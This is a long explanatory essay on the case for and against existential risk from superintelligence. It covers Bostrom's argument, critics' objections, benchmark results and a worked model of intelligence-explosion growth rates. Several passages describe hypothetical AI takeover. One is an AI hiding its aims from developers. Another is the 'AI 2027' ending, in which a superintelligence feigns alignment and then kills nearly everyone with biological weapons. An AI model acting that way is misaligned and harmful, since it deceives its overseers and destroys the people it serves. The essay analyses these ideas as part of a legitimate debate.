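# The Case Against Existential Risk from Superintelligence

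## The argument for existential risk and what a critic has to show

Existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility that people will build machines far more capable than themselves, and that those machines will wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future. The idea goes back to a 1965 paper. It reached a wide audience in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and it has since influenced technology companies and charitable giving. Its critics raise quite different objections, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as one.

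### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers, often many billions of them. Training sets those numbers automatically. The program produces an output, a procedure scores it, and the numbers shift slightly so that the next output scores better. Programmers design the procedure and choose the data, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, and it can surprise them. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out a task over many steps.

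Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't qualify because it is good at only one thing. The definition also requires far less than omniscience. Advocates differ on how far a superintelligence would exceed human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level, and David Chalmers, who discusses a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. There is no agreed scale for measuring such differences, so the figures are best read as rough indications of what advocates have in mind.

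Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, so that each improved system is better at making the next improvement. An intelligence explosion is a sustained period in which this process makes machine intelligence grow at an accelerating rate. The Singularity is the break in human history that such an explosion would cause.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half covers futures in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) quotes a survey that asked AI researchers about a similar pair of outcomes, extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A disaster that killed millions of people would not qualify if civilization recovered from it.

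### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Thorstad). Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The weak point is the move from better machines to an explosion, because a machine might design a better successor and still find each further improvement harder than the last. Good wrote little here about danger, except that the machine should be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

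Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the Singularity in a 1993 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky made it a subject of research at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He drew attention to the question of what goals the machine would have, which Good had addressed only in a proviso.

Bostrom's book gave the argument its standard form. As the policy researcher Miles Brundage (2015) describes it in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, the book goes through the ways superintelligence might arise, argues that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic, and then looks for strategies to avoid it. Bostrom argues that digital minds have large advantages over brains because people can copy them, edit them and give them more memory and processing power. In his account, their intelligence grows at a rate that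 depends on the effort applied and the difficulty of further progress. One project might get so far ahead of its rivals that it could achieve its goals, whatever they were, on a global scale. A highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom hedged all this heavily, and the passage on expert opinion that Brundage quotes allows for a wide range of outcomes, some extremely good.

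Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, dropped the hedging in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares explained in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk that "it" is artificial superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky mean the title literally for any developer who uses methods like today's. They ask developers to stop, whereas Bostrom had asked them to take great care.

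### The five-step argument

The later versions differ in tone and in the weight they give to speed, but the full case has five steps.

1. Superintelligence is feasible, because brains are physical systems that produce intelligence and no known law caps intelligence at the human level.
2. It arrives fast, because AI systems that can do AI research would speed up the making of their own successors, leaving people little time to react during the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.
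3. It has overwhelming power, because a system that plans, invents and persuades better than any person or institution could gain control of the resources it needs to defeat them.
4. Its goals conflict with human survival, because training shapes goals only indirectly, and a system that pursues something its developers did not intend (a mismatch known as misalignment) would probably find people to be an obstacle.
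5. People fail to correct it in time, because a capable system has reason to hide its aims and competing developers have reason to press on.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski, one of the argument's better-known critics, breaks it down differently. In a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, published on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), he listed six premises that Bostrom's argument needs to reach its conclusion of disaster. Four concern feasibility: thinking minds exist; the brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter; many kinds of mind are possible, including some far smarter than ours; and computers still have plenty of room to become smaller and faster. The other two concern speed: an artificial mind would run on the time scale of electronics and could move to a new design without years of schooling; and it would find it useful to improve itself, whatever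 its goals.

Compared with the five steps, Cegłowski's list gives more detail on how a superintelligence might come to exist, but it has no separate premises about power, conflicting goals or failed correction, which appear only in the conclusion. Someone could accept all six premises and expect a superintelligence within years, yet still have no reason to think that it would turn on humanity or that it would win if it did. The list therefore obscures some of the claims most open to challenge. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) also separates two questions that the talk combines: whether the core idea is correct, and whether the attitudes and policies it seems to encourage are sensible. Objections to those attitudes would not show that the core idea is wrong.

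### Impossible, improbable or unsupported

A critic who rejects the five-step argument may be claiming that the outcome is impossible, that it is improbable, or that nobody has supplied adequate evidence for it. These claims differ a good deal in strength and in what a critic must do to support them.

To show that the outcome is impossible, a critic needs a principle that rules out at least one indispensable step under every design and for every developer. Cegłowski opens with a case where physicists came close to this. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos were asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that it would not, with a satisfactory margin, and they trusted the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. There is no comparable theory of intelligence. Brundage observed in 2015 that AI researchers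 lacked a robust consensus on what intelligence is and how far anyone could improve it, and without such a theory it is hard to see how a proof of impossibility would begin. Many claims that sound like claims of impossibility are narrower. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, states that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". Even if this is true of those two companies, another developer with another method could succeed later.

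Arguing that the outcome is improbable requires less, but the critic still has to give reasons for thinking that at least one necessary step will probably fail, or that several doubtful steps together leave only a small chance. Combining the doubts about separate steps is a problem in itself. How small the chance must be depends on what the critic wants to show. A one-in-a-hundred chance of human extinction is improbable in the ordinary sense, but few people would think it safe to ignore. A critic who wants to show that the danger is imaginary has to defend a much lower figure than one who only wants to show that catastrophe is not the most likely outcome.

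The third claim, that the argument is unsupported, is the most modest, and Thorstad's paper defends it carefully. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and says that the reasons for scepticism about explosive growth do not show that such growth is physically impossible. They do mean that its advocates must produce strong arguments, and Thorstad finds that Chalmers and Bostrom have not done so. A critic of this kind has to examine the best existing arguments and show where each falls short, rather than ridicule a weak version.

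An unsupported claim may still be true, so a critic needs a further premise to show that it is unlikely. Thorstad relies on a low starting probability. He calls the growth claims extraordinary, meaning that they are implausible before anyone looks at the specific evidence, and infers that they deserve little credence until that evidence arrives. The inference is sound if one shares his starting point, but a reader who thinks that machines doing AI research would naturally accelerate it will not find the claims extraordinary and will need less persuading. Unlike a proof of impossibility, a verdict of "unsupported" can also go out of date, and Thorstad's 2024 paper assesses the arguments that existed then.

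Critics often move between these claims without saying so. In remarks reproduced by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that believers in the risk lay out a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". This objection is that the argument is poorly supported. Pinker has also called the resulting scenarios preposterous, which means they are wildly improbable, but a list of dubious assumptions does not establish that by itself. A critic would also have to show that the assumptions are likely to be false and that the conclusion depends on them.

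### Why refuting the Singularity does not refute the risk

The step about speed is the only one of the five that the argument doesn't need. Suppose AI improves steadily over several decades through ordinary research, with no intelligence explosion. Companies and governments could still hand more and more of their work to AI systems, until those systems ran most of the economy and the armed forces. If the systems' goals conflicted with human survival and people failed to notice or act, the same catastrophe would still happen, but it would take longer.

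The other steps have no such substitute. If superintelligence is not feasible, it poses no risk. A superintelligence that had no means of overpowering people could do damage, but humanity would survive. If its goals were compatible with human survival, the main remaining danger would be people using it against one another, a serious problem with its own literature. And if people corrected every dangerous system in time, the catastrophe would not occur.

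Machine intelligence could grow too slowly to count as an intelligence explosion and still be hard for a society to handle, as Thorstad's own arithmetic illustrates. He points out that if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow for what most authors mean by an explosion. But a government would then have less than one working life to adapt its laws, economy and defences to a thousandfold change.

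A successful attack on the Singularity weakens the case for existential risk but does not end it, because a defender can drop the speed step. In the fast version, a single system can outrun every rival and regulator. In a slow version, people see many weaker systems first, have time to study their failures, and can build defences with the help of other AI systems, so it is harder to argue that they fail to correct the danger. The Singularity does not establish the risk either, because its advocates, as Thorstad notes, also describe a happy ending in which machines become capable enough to let humanity live on in digital form.

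### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

The best-known current version of the dispute is a public exchange between Pinker and Alexander that ran from September to November 2026. Pinker had expressed scepticism about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In 2022 the two discussed whether language models would keep improving with scale, alongside the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalled that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, then a leading OpenAI model, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander later co-wrote "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until its developers believe its goals are no longer a problem,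 then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

On September 20, 2026, irritated by Pinker's posts on social media, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because, he said, debates before an audience reward zingers and are a poor way to find the truth. He offered four written arguments instead and stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. Alexander (2026) replied on October 6 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreeing that debates are a poor way to find the truth and answering the four arguments in order. Pinker's much longer response, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), appeared on November 23. It opened with the ending of "AI 2027" and Alexander's estimates, from one in five to one in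 three, of the chance that AI will extinguish humanity. Four days later, Pinker continued his case in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, on the podcast of the sceptic Michael Shermer (2026).

The two men agree on more than their tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satirical review of their exchange in Rand's voice, Hollis Robbins notes that both consider AI dangerous and think governments should regulate it but not ban it.

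Pinker and Alexander disagree first about what intelligence is. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. On this view, talk of superintelligence treats a collection of separate skills as a single quantity and then extrapolates it to "perfect omniscience". Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the plain sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that at some point they will exceed humans. He says his argument needs nothing more complicated. This is a reasonable answer to Pinker's first objection, since neither Bostrom's definition nor Alexander's extrapolation involves omniscience. It also does not depend on an intelligence explosion, so objections to explosive growth do not apply to it. But it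 supports only the feasibility step, because a machine can exceed human intelligence without having the power or the goals to destroy humanity. Pinker's remark about observation and experiment also bears on power, because a system that has to run experiments cannot develop a decisive weapon by thought alone.

There are also disagreements about the later steps of the argument. According to Robbins, Pinker sees the machines' reliance on people for chips and electricity as a safeguard against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. Alexander believes that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended. He sees only two acceptable futures, in which either research on controlling such goals keeps pace with AI or minds smarter than ours are permanently banned. Accepting such a ban is hard to reconcile with the agreement not to ban AI, unless that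 agreement covers only systems that don't become smarter than us.

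## Whether machines can surpass human intelligence

Alexander extrapolates from the GPT models, arguing that because each is more intelligent than the last, a later one will be more intelligent than people. Critics reject this argument for different reasons. Pinker and several philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single thing that a machine can have more of. A smaller group argues on mathematical grounds that machines will always remain below the human level. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, and Gary Marcus think machines could surpass people one day, but not with today's methods.

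### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Psychologists have measured intelligence for more than a century without agreeing on what it is. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the writer Mike Brock (2026) quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and cites Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who gathered about seventy expert definitions, no two of them quite the same. Brock concludes that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence is a quantity. But the lack of an agreed definition proves little by itself, because people ranked things as hotter or colder for centuries before physicists could define temperature, and they mostly got the ranking right. A critic has to show that rankings of intelligence are unreliable.

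In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) attack the "linear model", which places every intelligent being on one scale. They define general intelligence as using information to reach many different goals in many different settings. Measuring this with one number requires sorting all possible tasks into types and weighting each type, and no set of weights is more correct than its rivals. Equally reasonable formulas might therefore give the same system very different scores. The human level is also a poor marker on such a scale, because people learn languages easily but do arithmetic badly, and a standard built around that profile reflects the history of one species.

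They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains, worse than people in others, and liable to make odd mistakes even where it is strongest. If they are right, a single test result is weak evidence for or against outstanding general ability, whether it is a silly error or a high IQ score, which language models can already achieve. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also wants better ways to measure machine cognition, and in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) she discusses why AI doesn't reason as people do.

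Pinker reaches a similar position from psychology. If an intelligent system is a mechanism suited to certain problems, enlarging it makes it better at those problems, but not necessarily at others. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Robbins puts the objection as a question, "Smarter at what?" He adds that machines can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, but this is also true of people, so it can't keep machines below human intelligence.

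Alexander answers that the skills do tend to go together. People who score well on one kind of mental test usually score well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*, which Pinker himself has written about. Alexander cites studies that find a similar structure in rats, primates and birds, and suggests that differences in intelligence between species may be due largely to the number of neurons. He sees the same pattern in successive AI models, where those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

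The pattern in AI models is the most relevant part of this evidence, and it counts against Pinker's view. Work on chess programs made them better only at chess, while each new generation of language models improved at many tasks. Still, a correlation doesn't show that one ability underlies the others. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has argued that *g* is an artefact. On his account, if each test draws on many separate abilities, and the tests overlap, the scores will correlate anyway. Developers also tend to give a new model more computing power, more data and better training at once, which could improve many distinct skills together. The uneven profile that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe is compatible with all the evidence Alexander cites.

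A defender can also argue without the disputed concept of general intelligence, as Chalmers has shown. He picks two specific capacities, G and H, such as programming ability and some kind of scientific reasoning. He then assumes that people can build systems better than themselves at G, that each gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems with more of it, and that a large enough gain in G always brings some gain in H. If nothing intervenes, both capacities end up far above the human level. Whether G and H are linked in this way is an empirical question. Chalmers thinks such a link is more likely for scientific ability than for happiness, and he notes that it only has to hold for some type of system that people can build. Whether G would keep increasing is a separate question, about speed and diminishing returns.

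Bostrom's definition doesn't require a single scale either. A system that beats people at virtually every task outscores them under almost any weighting of the tasks, so the objection doesn't rule out superintelligence. It does undermine graphs with "intelligence" on one axis, and it is a good reason not to infer that a system with superhuman ability in mathematics must soon have superhuman ability in diplomacy.

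### Gödel's theorem

The usual arguments that machines can match human intelligence start from biology. The brain is a physical machine, so a detailed enough simulation of it should behave like a brain. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it too. Chalmers, who sets out both arguments, admits that a simulated brain would only equal a human one, though it could run on faster hardware and in large groups. Anyone who thinks superhuman machines are impossible has to find a flaw in this reasoning or an obstacle it overlooks.

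The best-known attempt to show that machines cannot match human minds uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems, so a computer can list everything the system proves. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that is true exactly when it has no proof in F. If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, the sentence is true but F cannot prove it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the idea in two books.

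1. Suppose that a machine could reproduce everything a human mathematician is able to prove. Its output would be the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine cannot prove it.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore prove something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the starting assumption.

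The third step depends on an unstated assumption that the mathematician knows F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that a complete description of their own mathematical reasoning is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960, and nobody has found a convincing way around it. Mathematicians have no guarantee that their reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years building arithmetic on axioms that turned out to be inconsistent.

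Penrose thinks that the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that even if this were true, machines could still surpass humans, because engineers could in principle build devices that use the same processes. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is also little help in judging whether humans or machines are better at mathematics. Gödel sentences rarely come up in ordinary research, so a machine that can't prove its own Gödel sentence might still solve problems that people have failed to solve for a century.

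### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2022) argue that the limits of mathematical modelling rule out a machine with human intelligence. Anything that runs on a computer is a mathematical model, they say, so such a machine would need an adequate model of the brain and nervous system, which produce intelligence in people. The brain and nervous system are a complex system. Such a system exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes its own parts and how they interact, and behaves differently in different contexts. Physicists can predict a planet's orbit because the same few equations hold throughout. No fixed set of equations describes a complex system in that way, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can write the model needed to build the machine.

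They extend this to machine learning. A model trained on examples works when new cases resemble those examples, but a complex system keeps producing new kinds of behaviour, so past samples are a poor guide to what it will do next.

The argument depends on the assumption that a machine must model the human system to match its abilities. Engineers often match a system's performance without modeling it. Chess programs beat grandmasters without simulating a grandmaster's brain, and language models hold conversations although nobody has written down equations for conversation. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess has fixed rules, and that a language model will fail when a conversation turns to something new. Language models sometimes do fail this way, but so do people, and the argument gives no reason to expect machines to make more errors than people. To surpass human intelligence, a machine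 has to handle unfamiliar situations better than people do, which is a much lower standard than predicting a complex system correctly.

### The intractability theorem

A team of cognitive scientists and computer scientists makes a more technical argument. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) present a proof that no practical method can produce human-like AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can sample error-free data at will and use any method, including ones not yet invented.

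Each item of data pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that responds suitably a little more often than chance. If a tenth of all possible behaviours would suit a situation, the program must succeed a little more than a tenth of the time. The margin over chance can shrink as the length *n* of a situation's description grows, as long as it eventually stays above 1/*n^d* for some fixed number *d*. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning and conclude that it is intractable, meaning that any method would need astronomical amounts of time and data in situations of realistic complexity.

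The proof is a reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. The solver can sample inputs with their yes-or-no outputs, and must determine whether some short, efficient program predicts every output or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A learner good enough for AI-by-Learning would beat chance only in the first case, so it could be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Since nobody can solve that problem efficiently, no such learner exists.

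In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies the gap in the proof. The reduction needs a learner that can handle any distribution a computer can sample efficiently, because Perfect-vs-Chance can supply data from any of them. Human behaviour is one particular distribution with a great deal of structure. Chess players, for instance, make legal moves. Guerzhoy concludes that the theorem shows only that no method can learn every such distribution, which was well known. No practical learner can predict the output of a cryptographic hash function, for example, because its designers made it look random, but it doesn't follow that human behaviour is equally hard to learn.

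He also shows that the same proof would rule out tasks machines have already learned. If one replaces "situation and behaviour" with "photograph and label", the same mathematics implies that no machine can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

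Guerzhoy thinks that repairing the proof would require an exact definition of "human-like" and a proof that the hard cases occur in human behaviour. Human working memory is small, and people usually work through a long algorithm on paper. If the data include those written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. That would weaken the argument that the hard cases must occur because people can carry out any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones. A repaired proof would also have to consider inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others, because the right bias can make a hard problem manageable. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is achievable. Even a sound version of the theorem would cover only systems that have to behave like people, and a machine could surpass people at mathematics or engineering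 without resembling them.

### Whether present methods will run out

LeCun and Marcus make a narrower claim about language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. LeCun has argued that their errors accumulate. If each token has an independent probability *e* of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1% and an answer of 500 tokens, that probability is less than 1%. But a model that checks its work, runs code and starts again after a mistake violates the assumptions that errors are independent and permanent. His stronger argument is that text leaves out most of what a small child learns by watching and handling things, so human-level AI needs a world model, an internal model of how situations develop and how actions change them.

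Marcus holds that neural networks generalize unreliably beyond their training examples and recommends combining them with explicit symbols and rules. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis collected examples of the models' blunders. Early GPT models could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added one, a question GPT-4 later answered easily. In the 2022 exchange, Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid such mistakes, because huge training sets "at best compensate" for the lack of a world model. He allowed that larger models might avoid them, but said this would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was also struck by GPT-3's blunders, but Aaronson recalls him as terrified of how powerful such systems would become.

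By late 2026 the strongest evidence against an early limit came from mathematics. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes AI going from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alexander adds that an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

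Another result concerns how quickly computers can multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices. Decades of human work had brought the number of operations needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices down to about *n*^2.37, and many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable and the best possible.

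These results refute the claim that such systems can only rearrange what people have already written. No text contained the exponent 9/4, and many experts expected something else. The results are less damaging to Marcus's positive proposal, because OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and joining a neural network to exact symbolic tools is close to what he has recommended. The combination works, but mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for a machine. A proof is either valid or not, a computer can check it, and a system can make thousands of failed attempts at almost no risk.

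Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects, from classics to chemistry. Subject experts wrote its questions to be too hard for the models of the time. Phan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model scored 8% on the full set. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026. The newer model had tools, which account for part of the rise. A high score is good evidence of broad expert knowledge. However, the questions have short, definite answers, and Phan and colleagues warned from the start that a high score would not by itself demonstrate general intelligence or an ability to do independent research.

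Forecasting comes closer to open-ended judgment, because nobody knows the answers when the contest begins. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, as Agence France-Presse (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Metaculus separately compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the humans led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but had been 20 points a year before that. The questions still had definite outcomes within months. People get much slower and less certain feedback when they choose which scientific problem deserves ten years of work or whether to trust a business partner, and no comparable contest exists for such decisions.

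LeCun's diagnosis fits physical work best. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set it ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is more than LeCun's argument would lead one to expect from a system that learned largely from text, but far below what people manage with their own bodies. Specialized systems do better on narrower jobs. Google DeepMind (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This proof of concept covered a single kind of job and doesn't show that a robot could repair the plumbing in an unfamiliar building.

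Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest, and no publicly known system met it at the start of December 2026. But the claim that present methods would stall well below expert level has proved false in mathematics, and it looks weak across the academic subjects that exams can test. It could still be true of physical skill and of judgment that nobody can quickly check.

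### Where progress might level off

Growth in any technology slows eventually, and sceptics often say that apparently exponential growth will turn out to follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at the top. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander accepts this but asks why growth should slow now. He lists forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would steady, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth would slow. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to the evaluator METR's measurements of AI capabilities and forecast a slowdown, but the next model released exceeded their forecast.

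Someone who understands what drives a trend can sometimes calculate where it will end, as an engineer can calculate the top speed of a type of jet engine. When no one has that understanding, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has run for *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *r*) chance of running for at least *r* more. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, so *t* is seven. The trend then has a 7/9 chance (about 78%) of lasting at least two more years, and about a 22% chance of ending sooner.

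The rule is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing about the causes of progress, but it is weak support for superintelligence. It estimates how long progress will last, but not how much progress is needed to reach the human level. The estimate also changes with the starting date, and Alexander admits that he doesn't know what the rule's statistical assumption means for AI. Some of the causes are also known. Part of the progress comes from spending on data centres, which can't grow faster than the world economy for long. Alexander's own example of the airspeed record shows that a trend can stop for economic reasons before it reaches a physical limit. The record has stayed at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody found it worthwhile to develop something faster.

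Aircraft have flown many times faster than any bird. Their designers had no reason to stop where evolution did, and people who think machines can surpass human intelligence make the same argument about minds. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution, having only recently reached intelligence, were already close to its upper limit. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) adds that the range of human intelligence looks wide only to humans. The "village idiot" and Einstein have the same brain parts in nearly the same arrangement, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell the difference between them. On this view, a steadily improving machine would cross the whole human range quickly and keep improving.

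The history of computer chess supports half of this argument. The program Mac Hack was beating amateurs in 1967, but it took thirty more years for a machine to beat the world champion, so a small difference in brain design can take decades of engineering to close. Machines kept improving after that, however, and today's chess programs are far stronger than any person.

The best reason to expect a plateau near the human level is that language models learn from people. Training a system only to imitate human writing does little to make it better than the writers. Developers get past this by having models practise on problems where a program can check the answer, such as those in mathematics and coding, and in these fields the results of 2026 went beyond what people had achieved. Where only people can judge the answer, training may reward whatever they find convincing, and progress could slow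 at about the level where they can no longer tell a better answer from a worse one. This argument is plausible, but it predicts a plateau only in some fields. It could fail even there if models transfer what they learn in checkable fields to the rest, as the correlation between skills that Alexander describes suggests they would.

Buterin sets out a position that fits this mixed picture, in which AI keeps improving and changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but does not replace everything people do, at least for now. The forecasting results are compatible with this position. The bots closed a 20-point gap and then stayed roughly level with the professionals for two consecutive rounds, which could mean that the bots are about to pull ahead. It could also mean that both teams are near the limit of what anyone can predict from public information, in which case greater intelligence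 would add little to either side's score.

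## The model of an intelligence explosion

People who expect an intelligence explosion think each improvement in machine intelligence would bring the next one sooner. Whether this happens depends on how much a more capable system adds to research and how much harder the remaining research becomes. Good's 1965 argument considered only the first factor. Bostrom, Chalmers and Yudkowsky have each tried to account for both.

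### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom expresses the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by quality, so an hour of an expert's work counts for more than an hour of a novice's. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence requires. Intelligence grows twice as fast if optimization power doubles or recalcitrance halves.

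The effort comes from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. At first, people do nearly all the work. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system starts to contribute more than everyone else combined. After that, every gain in intelligence substantially increases the effort available for the next.

The equation is true by the definition of recalcitrance, so no rate of progress could refute it. It yields a prediction only when someone specifies how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. It also treats intelligence as a single number, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticize. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, defends Bostrom on this point. Bostrom called the single number a simplification and offered his equations "for illustration only".

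### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount every year. One that grows exponentially is multiplied by the same factor every year, so its doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

Real quantities don't become infinite, so a hyperbolic model must fail before the date when its curve reaches infinity. Thorstad gives the example of a famous 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026. The population grew very fast for a while, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but then its growth slowed. He therefore argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion must show that rapid growth would last while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude.

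A worked example shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, with *I* = 1 at the crossover. The outside world contributes a constant effort of 1 and the system contributes *I*, so optimization power is *k*(1 + *I*). The constant *k*, which sets the overall pace, is ln 2 / 18 per month, or about 0.0385.

Suppose recalcitrance is 1/*I*, so that a unit of intelligence costs half as much once the system is twice as intelligent. Dividing by 1/*I* is the same as multiplying by *I*:

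d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*)*I*

The solution, with *t* in months, is *I*/(1 + *I*) = ½ × 2^(*t*/18). Intelligence doubles when 2^(*t*/18) reaches 4/3, after about 7.5 months. It becomes infinite when 2^(*t*/18) reaches 2, at 18 months. The table compares this with the results of two other assumptions about recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance | Type of growth | First doubling | Second doubling | Thousandfold rise |
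|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*I* (falling) | hyperbolic | 7.5 months | 4.7 months | 18 months |
| 1 (constant) | close to exponential | 10.5 months | 13.3 months | 13 years |
| *I* (rising) | close to linear | 15.4 months | 38.7 months | 2,100 years |

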